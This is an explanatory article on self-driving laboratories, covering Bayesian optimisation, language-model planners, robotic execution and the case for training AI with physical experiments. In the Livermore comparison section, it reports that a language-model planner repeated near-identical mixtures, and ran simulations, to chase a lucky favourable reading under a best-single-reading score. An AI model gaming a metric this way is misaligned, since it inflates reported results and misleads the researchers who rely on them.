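# Self-driving laboratories: how AI-designed experiments are run by robots, and whether simulation can replace them

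## What is a self-driving laboratory, and why build one?

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses earlier results to choose each experiment, and machines carry it out. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists build these laboratories to find things such as a better catalyst, a new drug candidate or the recipe that gets the most product from a reaction. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, identify three parts: automated instruments, an AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the instruments and stores the data. They also think that each laboratory in the first generation has worked on only a small range of problems.

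An experiment here is a physical test in which a person or a machine sets the conditions and measures how a material responds. A simulation calculates what a physical system would do, using equations or a model trained on data. Simulations take few resources to run, but they can go wrong wherever the understanding behind them is wrong. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe simulations as representing the current state of understanding.

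### One turn of the closed loop

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple case from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, in which a robot had to match a colour. It had four liquids: plain water, and red, yellow and blue food colouring in water. It had to find volumes of the four liquids, totalling 250 microlitres (about five drops), whose mixture absorbs as much light as a target mixture at each of three wavelengths. One campaign, meaning one series of closed-loop experiments with a stated goal, consisted of 48 mixtures.

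In the first campaign, the opening 12 mixtures were random because the software had no results to learn from. For each later mixture, the software fitted a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicted the absorbance of any mixture and estimated how uncertain that prediction was. The software then picked the next mixture by Bayesian optimisation, a method that weighs likely gain against uncertainty. The robot arm took a fresh pipette tip, put the four volumes into one of the 96 small wells of a plastic plate, and mixed them by sucking the liquid up and pushing it out again. An instrument called a plate reader measured the absorbance and returned three numbers. The software compared them with the target, added them to its data and refitted the model, so the next choice took into account a mixture made less than five minutes earlier.

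This cycle of choosing an experiment, running it, measuring the result and choosing the next one is called the closed loop. In that first campaign, the 21st mixture matched the target to within the plate reader's error, and the best match kept improving until about the 35th. On another target, the method failed to find a match in 48 tries.

A plate reader will not give exactly the same reading for two identical mixtures, so researchers measure this random variation by repeating the same experiment. These repeats are called replicates, and without them nobody can tell whether a mixture that scored slightly better is better or scored higher by chance. Researchers also run controls, which are samples whose outcome they already know or expect. Running them beside the other samples shows whether the experiment worked. In a search for a catalyst, one control might be a vial that holds everything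 except the catalyst and should yield almost nothing. If it yields plenty, something other than the catalyst is causing the reaction, and the yields in the other vials are weaker evidence that their catalysts work.

The same loop used for food colouring works for a chemical reaction, but the search is much harder. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* lists the choices a chemist has to make: catalyst, solvent, temperature, pressure and concentration. Ten options for each would make 100,000 combinations. The traditional shortcut is to change one factor at a time, but *Catalysing (organo-)catalysis* points out that this tends to miss interactions between factors. The best temperature for one catalyst may be a poor one for another, and a chemist who fixed the temperature first would never find out. Statistical plans that vary several factors at once do catch interactions, but the number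 of experiments they need soon becomes impractical. This is why it is appealing to choose each experiment based on the results of the last.

A self-driving laboratory can work with very few experiments. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an operator gives a language-model agent 20 experiments to raise the yield of a reaction. The agent can vary the chemicals, the light intensity, and the time in the reactor, from 2 to 90 minutes. It must also decide how many of the 20 experiments to use as starting points and how many to use for the search itself. The hardware can also be ordinary. The enzyme laboratory in *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* is built around a commercial pipetting station that can also heat and shake samples, with a robot arm to carry plates and a plate reader to measure them.

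### Automation, screening and cloud laboratories

Robots were becoming more common in analytical chemistry by the 1980s, but most automated laboratories are still not self-driving. In the usual arrangement, described by Sparkes and colleagues, a scientist sets up a sequence of steps, the system carries them out, and the scientist analyses the results. Such a system can run ten thousand samples without any result affecting how the next sample is handled. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) counts an automated laboratory as self-driving only when its feedback loop includes both choosing experiments and interpreting results.

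In high-throughput screening, a scientist draws up a list of candidates and machines test them all. A self-driving laboratory tests only some of the candidates, using the results so far to choose what to test next. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a campaign by Li and colleagues on a light-driven reaction with 4,500 possible combinations of catalyst and other ingredients. The campaign tested 107 of them and raised the best yield from 71% to 88%, while random selection reached 75%. The yields of the other 4,393 combinations remain unknown, whereas a full screen would have measured them. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) criticised the screening systems of their day because the machines could run huge numbers of experiments, but nobody designed each one to test a particular hypothesis.

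In a cloud laboratory, scientists send instructions by computer to a central facility, which runs the experiments and returns the data. The facility may use many robots, but the scientist still decides what to run. Jessop-Fabre and Sonnenschein (2019), in *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*, distinguish cloud laboratories, which carry out a person's instructions, from robot scientists, which also produce the hypotheses and experimental designs. A cloud laboratory can easily become part of a self-driving laboratory, though, if a program sends the orders and chooses each one based on the previous results. Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry is close to being one. According to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), it offers 60,000 square feet of shared space with more than 80 major instruments, and its software turns goals written in plain language into instrument commands.

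Researchers rate the autonomy of laboratories on different scales, which do not agree. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars, and places a handful of laboratories at the fourth, "high autonomy". King's scale has six levels, from 0 to 5, and a laboratory that picks its own experiments to answer a question set by people would reach only level 3. King's scale seems more informative for judging claims about automated science, because it separates running experiments unaided from deciding which questions are worth asking. The term "high autonomy" also overstates how well laboratories run experiments unaided, since Wu and colleagues' paper is mainly about how a person can step in by remote control when a robot has, for instance, dropped a vial.

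### From Adam to language-model planners

Scientists first used AI to analyze data that people had collected. DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s, worked out the structures of molecules from measurements of their fragments. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990.

The first robot scientist worked on baker's yeast. Yeast with one gene deleted may lose the ability to make a compound it needs, but it grows again when given that compound. Which compound restores growth is a clue to what the missing gene did. In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, King and colleagues (2004) let software choose which combinations of strain and nutrient to test. It did about as well as human experimenters, at a third of the cost of always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth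 of the cost of picking at random. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* calls this a "rediscovery task" because the answers were already in textbooks, so it was a fair test of the method but produced no new biology.

The successor machine, Adam, which the group commissioned at the end of 2005, produced new biological findings. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to look for reactions that yeast carries out but whose responsible gene was unknown. For each reaction, it found genes that do the same job in other organisms, searched yeast for the most similar gene, and generated the hypothesis that this gene was responsible. The robot then grew the yeast strain that lacked the gene, with and without selected nutrients. It grew ordinary yeast in the same way as a control, and ran several replicates of each. Adam could start more than a thousand such experiments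 a day, each lasting up to five days.

King, Rowland and colleagues report results for 20 of Adam's hypotheses. Twelve had no earlier evidence and passed the usual statistical threshold. Six more turned out to be known already, because Adam's gene database was incomplete. The researchers treated these six as an accidental control for the method, and five of them passed the same threshold. Of the remaining two hypotheses, one missed the threshold and the other passed but was probably wrong. In that case, Adam concluded that a certain gene makes the enzyme glutaminase, when the gene is known to help regulate metabolism in another way that could produce the same growth pattern. Sparkes and colleagues trace the mistake to Adam's model, which did not include that kind of regulation. Adam's evidence was also indirect, since it measured growth and not enzymes. The researchers checked three genes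 by hand with direct enzyme tests, and all three results agreed with Adam's, but only two of those genes belong to the twelve. The researchers called the knowledge "modest" and advised keeping a technician nearby.

A second robot, Eve, applied the loop to early drug discovery. King, who led both projects, regards Eve as the direct ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories because it searched for good compounds, whereas Adam had tested explanations. He has a stake in that account, but most of the well-known laboratories of the 2020s do follow Eve's pattern, including a mobile robot that mixed light-driven catalysts, and A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders.

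Researchers then began using language models as planners. Coscientist, in 2023, connected a language model to web search, code and laboratory equipment to plan and carry out chemical experiments, and ChemCrow gave a language model specialist chemistry tools. In three of the six campaigns at Livermore, a language model, Claude Opus 5, replaced the Bayesian optimiser. It wrote its own analysis code between experiments and repeated similar mixtures once it judged the remaining error to be noise. A language-model planner needs less custom programming, but King notes that a wrong command to a laboratory is more serious than a false sentence, because it can break equipment or hurt someone.

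### The argument for giving an AI a laboratory

One reason to build such laboratories is speed. *The convergent laboratory* credits a group led by Sargent with finding a record-setting catalyst in 5 weeks, against 60 weeks by ordinary methods, though the 60 is an estimate and nobody ran the slower search. The more ambitious reason concerns the AI itself, and it is the founding idea of Periodic Labs, a company that Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, launched in 2025 with $300 million from investors. Laid out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

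1. Checking a proof or a computer program costs almost nothing. Checking a claim about matter takes a physical test, which costs time and money.
2. The published record of science is finite and noisy, and it leaves out most failed experiments.
3. AI systems become good at whatever their training rewards, so they need a reliable check on their answers in any field where they are to excel.
4. An AI that can run physical tests therefore gains both a check on its ideas and new data to learn from.

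The third premise refers to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's environment is whatever it acts on and gets its scores from. In mathematics, a program that compares the model's answer with the right one is enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus said that the company wants to replace such graders with a laboratory: "Nature is our RL environment". The company's launch statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), says more bluntly that intelligence is "necessary, but not sufficient".

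The first premise is a fact, though the cost of a physical test varies enormously. A food-colouring mixture takes five minutes and Adam's yeast took days. Most of the second is fact too. Scientists rarely publish negative results, and Fedus described a physical property whose reported values differ by many orders of magnitude. Fedus went on to claim that the best a model trained on such figures can do is to reproduce the spread, and that is too strong. A careful reader can often discard a bad measurement by looking at how somebody made it. Nor is the literature as used up as Midha (2025), in *Investing in Periodic Labs*, implies in calling the internet "exhausted". In 1986 Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, purely by connecting papers that nobody had read together. (Midha's firm led the investment, and his complaint that leading models were terrible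 at analysing physics data concerned those of 2025.)

The rest of the argument is a set of bets, one of which is that practice in one kind of laboratory will make a model better at science in general. Periodic's first laboratory was to mix powders and heat them until they form a new material. Cubuk thought a robot like the one that makes coffee at San Francisco's airport could do this. The company has at least named a test it could fail, which is to make a material that superconducts (carries current without resistance) at ordinary pressure above the record temperature of about 135 kelvin. Success would be a great achievement in materials science, but it would not show that the skill carries over to other fields, such as biology.

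Another bet is that the laboratory can produce enough data. At full capacity, Adam started about a thousand experiments a day, while an automatic grader for arithmetic can mark that many answers in moments. The launch statement correctly points out that a single experiment can produce gigabytes of data, which helps with learning what materials look like. But each sample gives only one answer about whether the recipe worked, however much data it produces.

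Cubuk also said that a laboratory's signal is hard to "hack", meaning that a model cannot earn a good score without doing the task. This looks like the weakest point in the case, because the score depends on an instrument and on the assumptions of whoever reads it, and both can mislead. The Livermore robot measured colour at three wavelengths, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that two mixtures can agree at all three and differ elsewhere in the spectrum. A model rewarded only for those three measurements would get the same reward for either mixture. Adam's glutaminase result was a similar failure, since the growth curves were real but did not support the conclusion drawn from them.

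Cubuk told Physics Today, in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, that in solid-state physics "theory and simulations are not enough". That is a fair description of the field today, but it may not stay true. Some people expect simulators to become good enough to replace physical tests.

Even if every premise holds, the argument supports only giving an AI access to experiments, which people could run for it. Robots make it possible to run more experiments and keep a complete record of them. King, Rowland and colleagues observed that when a computer both plans and runs the work, it records full details of every experiment as a by-product, including failures that a human chemist would probably never have written up.

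## How does the AI choose the next experiment?

Most self-driving laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which suits searches where each experiment is expensive and no known formula predicts the result. As in the first colour-matching campaign at Livermore, the lab runs a few starting experiments and fits a model to the results. It then uses the model to choose the next experiment, runs it and refits the model, repeating these steps until the budget runs out or the result is good enough.

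Two parts of that loop determine what the laboratory tests. The fitted model, called the surrogate model, predicts a result for each untried condition and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A condition is one complete recipe, such as a particular catalyst, temperature and reaction time. The acquisition function combines each prediction and its uncertainty into one score, and the software runs the condition with the highest score.

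### The surrogate model

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It predicts the result at each condition as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation, and it assumes that similar conditions give similar results. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades as conditions grow further apart.

Suppose a chemist varies only the temperature of a reaction and, before any experiment, the model expects a yield of 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The first run, at 60 °C, gives 60%. With a common kernel, the correlation between the yields at two temperatures d degrees apart is

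ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, sets the distance over which yields stay alike. If ℓ is 10 °C, the correlation between 60 °C and 65 °C is 0.882. The model therefore moves its prediction for 65 °C 88.2% of the way from 40 to 60, to 57.6%. If the measurement is exact, the standard deviation there falls from 20 to 20√(1 − 0.882²), or 9.4. At 80 °C the correlation is only 0.135, so the model predicts 42.7% with a standard deviation of 19.8, almost as if the first run had never happened.

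The software adds the results of later runs to the same calculation, and it can add fast simulations as lower-quality data. In practice, it estimates the length scale and the size of the random error from the results. With only a dozen results, these estimates can be poor, which makes the standard deviations wrong too.

Catalysts and solvents do not lie on a scale as temperatures do, so the software can treat each one as an unrelated category or describe it by calculated properties of its molecules. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, found that such descriptions improved Bayesian optimisation on one set of reactions and made it worse on two others. Someone who knows the chemistry therefore still has to set up the model.

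Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, give an example from the mobile robot that mixed light-driven catalysts in their Liverpool laboratory. Three of the ten possible ingredients were dyes, and all three made the catalyst worse. The software learned to leave out each dye but could not form the general rule that dyes make the catalyst worse. With 100 dyes on the list, it would have had to consider them one at a time.

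### Expected improvement

The most widely used acquisition function is expected improvement, which *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) traces to Jonas Močkus and colleagues in 1978. Peter Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) derives it from a thought experiment. Imagine that only one experiment is left, and that afterwards the chemist will use the best recipe found. If the last result beats the old best, the gain is the difference between them. If it falls short, the gain is zero, because the old recipe is still there. Nobody knows the gain in advance, but the surrogate model gives a bell curve of possible results, and the average gain over that curve is

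EI = (m − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − f)/s

Here f is the best result so far, m is the predicted mean for the untried condition and s is the standard deviation of that prediction. The number z is how many standard deviations m lies above f, and it is negative if m is below f. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, which equals the chance that the condition beats the best result so far. φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. The first term rewards a high prediction, and the second rewards uncertainty.

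Say the best yield so far is 60%, and the software has to choose between two conditions, A and B:

| Condition | m | s | z | Φ(z) | φ(z) | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.242 | 2.2 |
| B | 55 | 15 | −0.33 | 0.369 | 0.377 | 3.8 |

The loop tests B, even though the model predicts that it will yield less than the current best of 60%. A would probably beat 60%, but only by 2 or 3 points. B has a 37% chance of beating it, and the average gain when it does is about 10 points. B also has a 16% chance of passing 70%, which A has practically no chance of doing. If B yields less than 60%, the laboratory has used up one experiment and still has its 60% recipe.

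Other rules can choose differently. Probability of improvement ranks candidates by Φ(z) alone, so it would pick A. Upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, and here it picks A if the multiple is below about 0.54 and B if it is above. For a chemist who has one run left and needs 61% to meet a specification, A is the right choice. The case for B also depends on its estimated standard deviation of 15 being about right. If the true value were 5, B's expected improvement would be only about 0.4.

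### When each experiment is expensive

Expected improvement ignores how much time or money an experiment takes. If A takes one hour and B takes three, the expected gain is 2.2 points an hour for A and 1.3 for B, so software that divides the gain by the time would choose A. Dividing by time or money may favour quick or cheap experiments that teach almost nothing. In the extreme case, the software would always pick the cheapest experiment, a strategy that the first yeast robot beat. *La Agente Óptima* lists instrument time as something its planner should learn to consider, so that it would prefer a short, fairly informative run to a much longer one that promises slightly more.

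Many laboratories run experiments in batches because a plate has 96 wells or an oven holds several samples. If the software simply took the ten highest-scoring conditions, they might be nearly identical. To avoid this, it can pick the highest-scoring condition, refit the model as if the experiment had given exactly the predicted result, and pick again. Expected improvement is zero at a condition already tested, as *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (2024) points out, so the software then picks a different condition.

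Running experiments in batches saves time but wastes some of them, because the planner cannot use one result to choose another experiment in the same batch. Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, had a robot at Argonne National Laboratory mix 128 samples of dye in batches of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Smaller batches generally gave a closer match but took longer, up to 8 hours 12 minutes when the robot mixed one sample at a time. The team ran each batch size only once, and the random opening guesses affected the results. The planner was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best recipes and varies them. A more elaborate planner, a Bayesian optimiser, did no better.

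Some conditions are dangerous, and others are impossible because the powder will not dissolve or the liquid is too thick for a pipette. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that software should account for these limits from the start when choosing experiments, and should also learn from failed runs where the limits are. The simplest way to enforce the limits is to remove forbidden conditions before scoring the candidates. A riskier way is to let the software try them and record a very poor score.

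That went wrong in one of the campaigns in *La Agente Óptima*. The goal was to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65°, and the program recorded every failure as 180°. It first proposed 60% ethanol, which the equipment could not make, and its next eight suggestions stayed below 20%. Later, two measurements at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, failed because a light had shifted slightly. The program recorded 180° for those too, so the model learned to avoid the most promising region. The language-model agent supervising the campaign spotted the error when it reviewed the results. It proposed retrying failed measurements and leaving them blank if the retry also failed, and the operator approved the new rule. The best angle then reached 68.1°, and a final experiment that the agent chose itself gave 67.8°. The agent concluded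 that these two ingredients probably could not reach 65°.

### Tests that separate hypotheses

Expected improvement is the wrong rule when the goal is an explanation. Nobody ran Adam's experiments to make yeast grow as fast as possible. The aim was to find out what a gene does, and for that the best test is the one most likely to shift the odds between the competing hypotheses. The usual measure is expected information gain. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, trace the Bayesian approach to designing experiments back to Lindley in 1956. The formula is

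EIG = H(now) − Σ p(y) H(after y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y, and p(y) is the probability of each. H is the entropy, or −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. It is zero when one hypothesis is certain and one bit when two are equally likely.

For the gene that Adam wrongly credited with making glutaminase, one hypothesis is that it makes the enzyme, and the other is that it regulates metabolism in some other way. If the two are equally likely, H is 1 bit. If both predict the same growth pattern, another growth test leaves the odds at 50:50 whatever the result, so its expected information gain is zero. Suppose a direct enzyme test comes out positive 90% of the time if the gene makes the enzyme and 10% of the time if it does not. Either result moves the odds to 90:10 in favor of one hypothesis, which reduces H to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53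 bits.

This calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list. Software using Adam's own model, which lacked that kind of regulation, would have had no basis for choosing the enzyme test. People, or a planner with wider knowledge, have to add the missing hypothesis.

Some rules fall in between, such as entropy search, which chooses the experiment expected to reveal the most about where the best condition lies. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) defines the value of a test as a combination of its gains in prediction, causal understanding, explanation and novelty, with penalties for cost and risk. That is a reasonable list of what a scientist wants, but somebody would have to put explanation and cost on the same scale before software could use it.

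### What language-model planners do differently

A language-model planner can replace both the surrogate model and the scoring rule. In MacKnight and colleagues' set-up, the prompt listed every available option, the goal and all the results so far. The model had to analyse the trends, form a hypothesis, explain its reasoning and recommend the next experiment.

The main advantage of using a language model is its knowledge of the literature. Cissé and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of their catalyst search, with 150 experiments per run and 20 repeats for each planner. Bayesian optimisation alone chose its first 50 experiments at random. In the hybrids, a language model chose the first 50, and the software then switched between the two methods. After 25 experiments, Bayesian optimisation had reached an average hydrogen production of 0.6 micromoles an hour, and the hybrids had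 reached 7.5 to 12.5, depending on the language model. After 150, Bayesian optimisation averaged 11.6 and the hybrids 20.2 to 25.3, out of a possible 28.4. The language models often started with general rules such as avoiding dyes and adding bases.

Part of that lead came from looking things up, because in some runs the language model found the group's own paper on this reaction. The paper did not directly give the best recipes, but a search on unstudied chemistry would have no such help. The lead was also over a plain version of Bayesian optimisation. A version built for problems with many variables did better, though still not as well as the hybrids. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that a fair test compares a language model with strong purpose-built optimisers, and much of the evidence in this area does not meet that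 standard.

Language models can also suggest conditions that nobody put on the list, whereas Bayesian optimisation can only rank the conditions it is given. When Cissé and colleagues' software prompted language models for recommendations at the end of a campaign, they typically suggested additives that had not been available. The models give their reasons in plain language, so a chemist can object to them, although a readable reason may still be wrong.

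Language models lack calibrated uncertainty. A forecaster is calibrated if things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The choice between A and B depended on the numbers 2 and 15, and a language model's verbal confidence is a poor substitute for them. MacKnight and colleagues saw signs of this problem. When measurements of the same recipe disagreed, the language models seemed to give too much weight to the best one. Some models also kept proposing experiments they had already run, despite being told not to, and finished with poor results. However, general models such as GPT-4o can be made to give numerical predictions with uncertainties, which Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026) fed into Bayesian optimisation in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*.

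Gupta and colleagues questioned something more basic, whether language models learn from the results at all. Their agents had five rounds of 128 genes each to find genes whose loss changes a cell's behaviour, with results taken from published tables. When the researchers shuffled the results so that each gene was given another gene's outcome, performance hardly changed. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. The models were apparently choosing genes from prior knowledge.

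Gupta and colleagues also say that classical methods consistently beat the language models, but this is mostly true of the small open models they tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more genes than either classical method on three of the five datasets, though the classical methods could use only the small models' numerical descriptions of the genes.

### Direct comparisons

The Livermore comparison, which Qin and colleagues published in November 2026, bears on that doubt. They made three target colours by mixing dyes at random, then ran one campaign of 48 mixtures with each planner on each target. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 called the volumes x and the readings y and never mentioned colour, so the model could not use knowledge of dyes. It could write and run Python code, which Gupta and colleagues' agents could not. The table gives the number of mixtures each planner needed to match the target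 within the plate reader's error, and the smallest error it reached in the campaign (in units of absorbance).

| Target | Bayesian: mixtures to match | Claude: mixtures to match | Bayesian: smallest error | Claude: smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | no match in 48 | 11 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

Claude matched every target sooner, which it could only have done by learning from the results. The comparison is weaker evidence that language models are better optimisers, because each planner had one attempt per target and the Bayesian optimiser used a standard kernel with default settings.

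The Bayesian optimiser also started with 12 random mixtures, while Claude started with five, consisting of one with equal volumes of all four liquids and four of a single liquid each. On each of the two targets that both planners matched, Claude needed 11 fewer mixtures, and its shorter opening accounts for seven of those. A Bayesian optimiser with the same opening might have come close, but nobody ran one. Claude also fitted straight lines and saturation curves, which suit the way absorbance rises with the amount of dye, and never used the Bayesian software available to it.

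The smallest errors are less informative than the match counts because the score was the best single reading, so a lucky reading could improve it. Late on, Claude repeated near-identical mixtures to try to get a favourable reading, and on the third target it ran simulations to work out how best to get one. Claude cost $20.83 for all three campaigns and took 19 seconds to choose a mixture, against 16 for the Bayesian optimiser. Both times are very short compared with the minutes the robot needed for each mixture.

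MacKnight and colleagues ran far more repeats but did no new chemistry. They used six published reaction datasets in which every combination had already been measured, so an "experiment" meant looking up the result. They tested 18 language models and six versions of Bayesian optimisation, running each for 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on every dataset. The leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single goal, and their lead was largest where good recipes were rare. Random choice did almost perfectly on one of the five, so that dataset is a poor test of how well either method chooses experiments.

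Bayesian optimisation did better than the language models on the sixth dataset, which had two goals, conflicting replicates and little-studied chemistry. Several language models improved on that dataset when the prompt included the original research paper. The models might have memorised some of the published answers, but they also did well on a dataset that was probably too recent to be in their training data. That dataset covered a type of reaction that chemists know very well. MacKnight and colleagues advise using Bayesian optimisation for continuous variables such as temperature, but none of their datasets included any. At Livermore, the volumes were continuous variables, and the language model did well.

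In July 2026, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, who work in the same Liverpool group as Cissé, ran a harder test in a real robotic laboratory. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* compared a language model with a team of chemists. Each side had 160 experiments to search 25 variables, with ingredients that included 12 inorganic semiconductor powders and four kinds of porous organic particle. According to the summary in *La Agente Óptima*, the language model kept to a narrow range of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The chemists tried more varied recipes and found a catalyst that was more active, on average, than those from two separate language-model runs. The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours thinking, while the model took about one hour and got through experiments twice as fast. A laboratory with plenty of robot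 time and few chemists might therefore still prefer the model.

Several groups now let a language model supervise Bayesian optimisation rather than replace it. In one setup in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), the language model picks the kernel and the scoring rule, and the Gaussian process proposes each experiment. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), the language model can adopt, adjust or overrule the surrogate's proposal.

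*La Agente Óptima* tested this kind of supervision on a real light-driven reaction and compared it with an earlier campaign in which people directed the Bayesian optimisation. The agent's campaign stopped after 23 experiments at a yield of 58.8%. The human-directed campaign ran for 50 experiments and reached 70.9%, and it had already reached 63.9% when it had spent as much on materials as the agent's campaign did in total. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall, including the language model's fees, and only two of its experiments gave no product, compared with 27 in the human-directed campaign. With only one campaign on each side, this is mild evidence that the agent wasted fewer experiments, but it doesn't suggest that the agent found better recipes.

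## How do robots carry out the experiments, and what do people still do?

The software usually describes an experiment as a short list of numbers, such as a few ratios and a temperature, but a robot needs an instruction for every movement. Writing those instructions is slow. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, has a robot called Big Kahuna that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a scientist who knows the chemistry and an engineer who knows the machine can spend weeks preparing one experiment for it.

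### From a design to a filled plate

In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent based on GPT-6 Astra make quantum dots at the University of Toronto. These crystals are so small that their size determines the colour of the light they give off. The design combined four amounts of a stabiliser, three amounts of thiourea (the source of sulfur) and four pH levels, giving 48 recipes. Each recipe was made twice, which filled a 96-well plate.

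The agent had to turn those ratios into volumes. Every well received 40 microlitres of cadmium solution, 90 of buffer to set the pH, and enough water to bring the total to 360. The stabiliser and thiourea solutions were as concentrated as the cadmium solution, so a recipe with one part stabiliser and three parts thiourea to one part cadmium needed 40 microlitres of stabiliser and 120 of thiourea, which left 70 for water.

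Next, the agent read the pipetting robot's settings to find out which pipettes and tips it had, and wrote a program of 236 commands. It checked that there was enough water and enough tips, then ran the program in a simulator with the same software version as the robot. Such a check catches a program that would run out of tips halfway, but not a mislabelled bottle or a blocked tip, because the simulator runs as if all labels are correct and all tips are clear. The agent then recorded a digital fingerprint of the file so that the robot's control system would reject any altered version. It sent the commands one at a time, recorded the state of the machine before each, and confirmed afterwards that nothing was still moving.

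A robot arm on a rail then took the plate through 19 stages. It took the plate to a sealing machine, set it on a stand to regrip it by the short side, and loaded it into a plate reader. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C for eight hours and measured every well each hour. Including a first reading before heating, the software saved about 26,000 numbers, along with a record of the run. The brightest wells were at the highest pH in the design. A closed loop would probably have tried a higher pH next, but Bai and colleagues report only this one plate, so the run tested how well the system carries out experiments, not how well it chooses them.

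In a closed loop, orchestration software must link all these steps without a person in between. *ChemOS*, an early example from 2020, mixed liquids to reach a given colour, pH and density. One module recommended a recipe, another translated it into commands for the available hardware, and a measuring station returned the results. The computers exchanged some files through the file-sharing service Dropbox.

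Instruments from different makers rarely accept the same commands. Two standards, SiLA 2 and OPC UA, now give them a common format for commands and data. In *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026) caution that many instruments still lack a proper description in such a format, and that successive software versions make the links hard to maintain. The orchestration software also has to schedule the work. The Toronto plate reader was busy for eight hours. A laboratory with one reader therefore has to time the chemistry on a second plate so that the plate does not wait half-reacted.

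### Fixed lines, flow reactors and general-purpose arms

Fixed lines, in which machines pass plates of a standard shape through the same series of instruments, run the most experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, has a line that can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. At 1,536 wells per plate, that is about 1,430 plates, and the line incubates, treats and photographs each one.

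According to Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, the fixed lines that spread from the 1990s needed safety enclosures, custom grippers and precise calibration, and most could do only the task they were built for. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, sells a more flexible system made of wheeled carts with robot arms, which customers can program for different sequences of steps. PNNL's Ginkgo system cost $47 million. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California has a smaller $1 million system for isolating microbes from the guts of cattle, which needs one engineer and one microbiologist.

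A flow reactor pumps the ingredients through a thin tube, where they react, so it needs no plates or robot arm. RoboChem-Flex, a platform on which Bai and colleagues also tested their agent, sends packets of 0.65 millilitres through 3.9 millilitres of tubing under a lamp. At 0.78 millilitres a minute, a packet spends 3.9 ÷ 0.78 = 5 minutes in the light. At a third of that speed it spends 15 minutes, so software can set the reaction time just by changing the pump speed. The packet then flows into an instrument that identifies its molecules by how they respond to a magnetic field.

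Flow reactors control time and light precisely with few moving parts, but solid particles can block the tube. In the agent's tests, measuring was the slow step, at about 22 minutes per measurement compared with 15 minutes for the longest reaction. Of ten runs, one failed during preparation, and the researchers excluded another because its packet broke up. The agent ran each remaining recipe only once and the results were close, so it is unclear which recipe was best.

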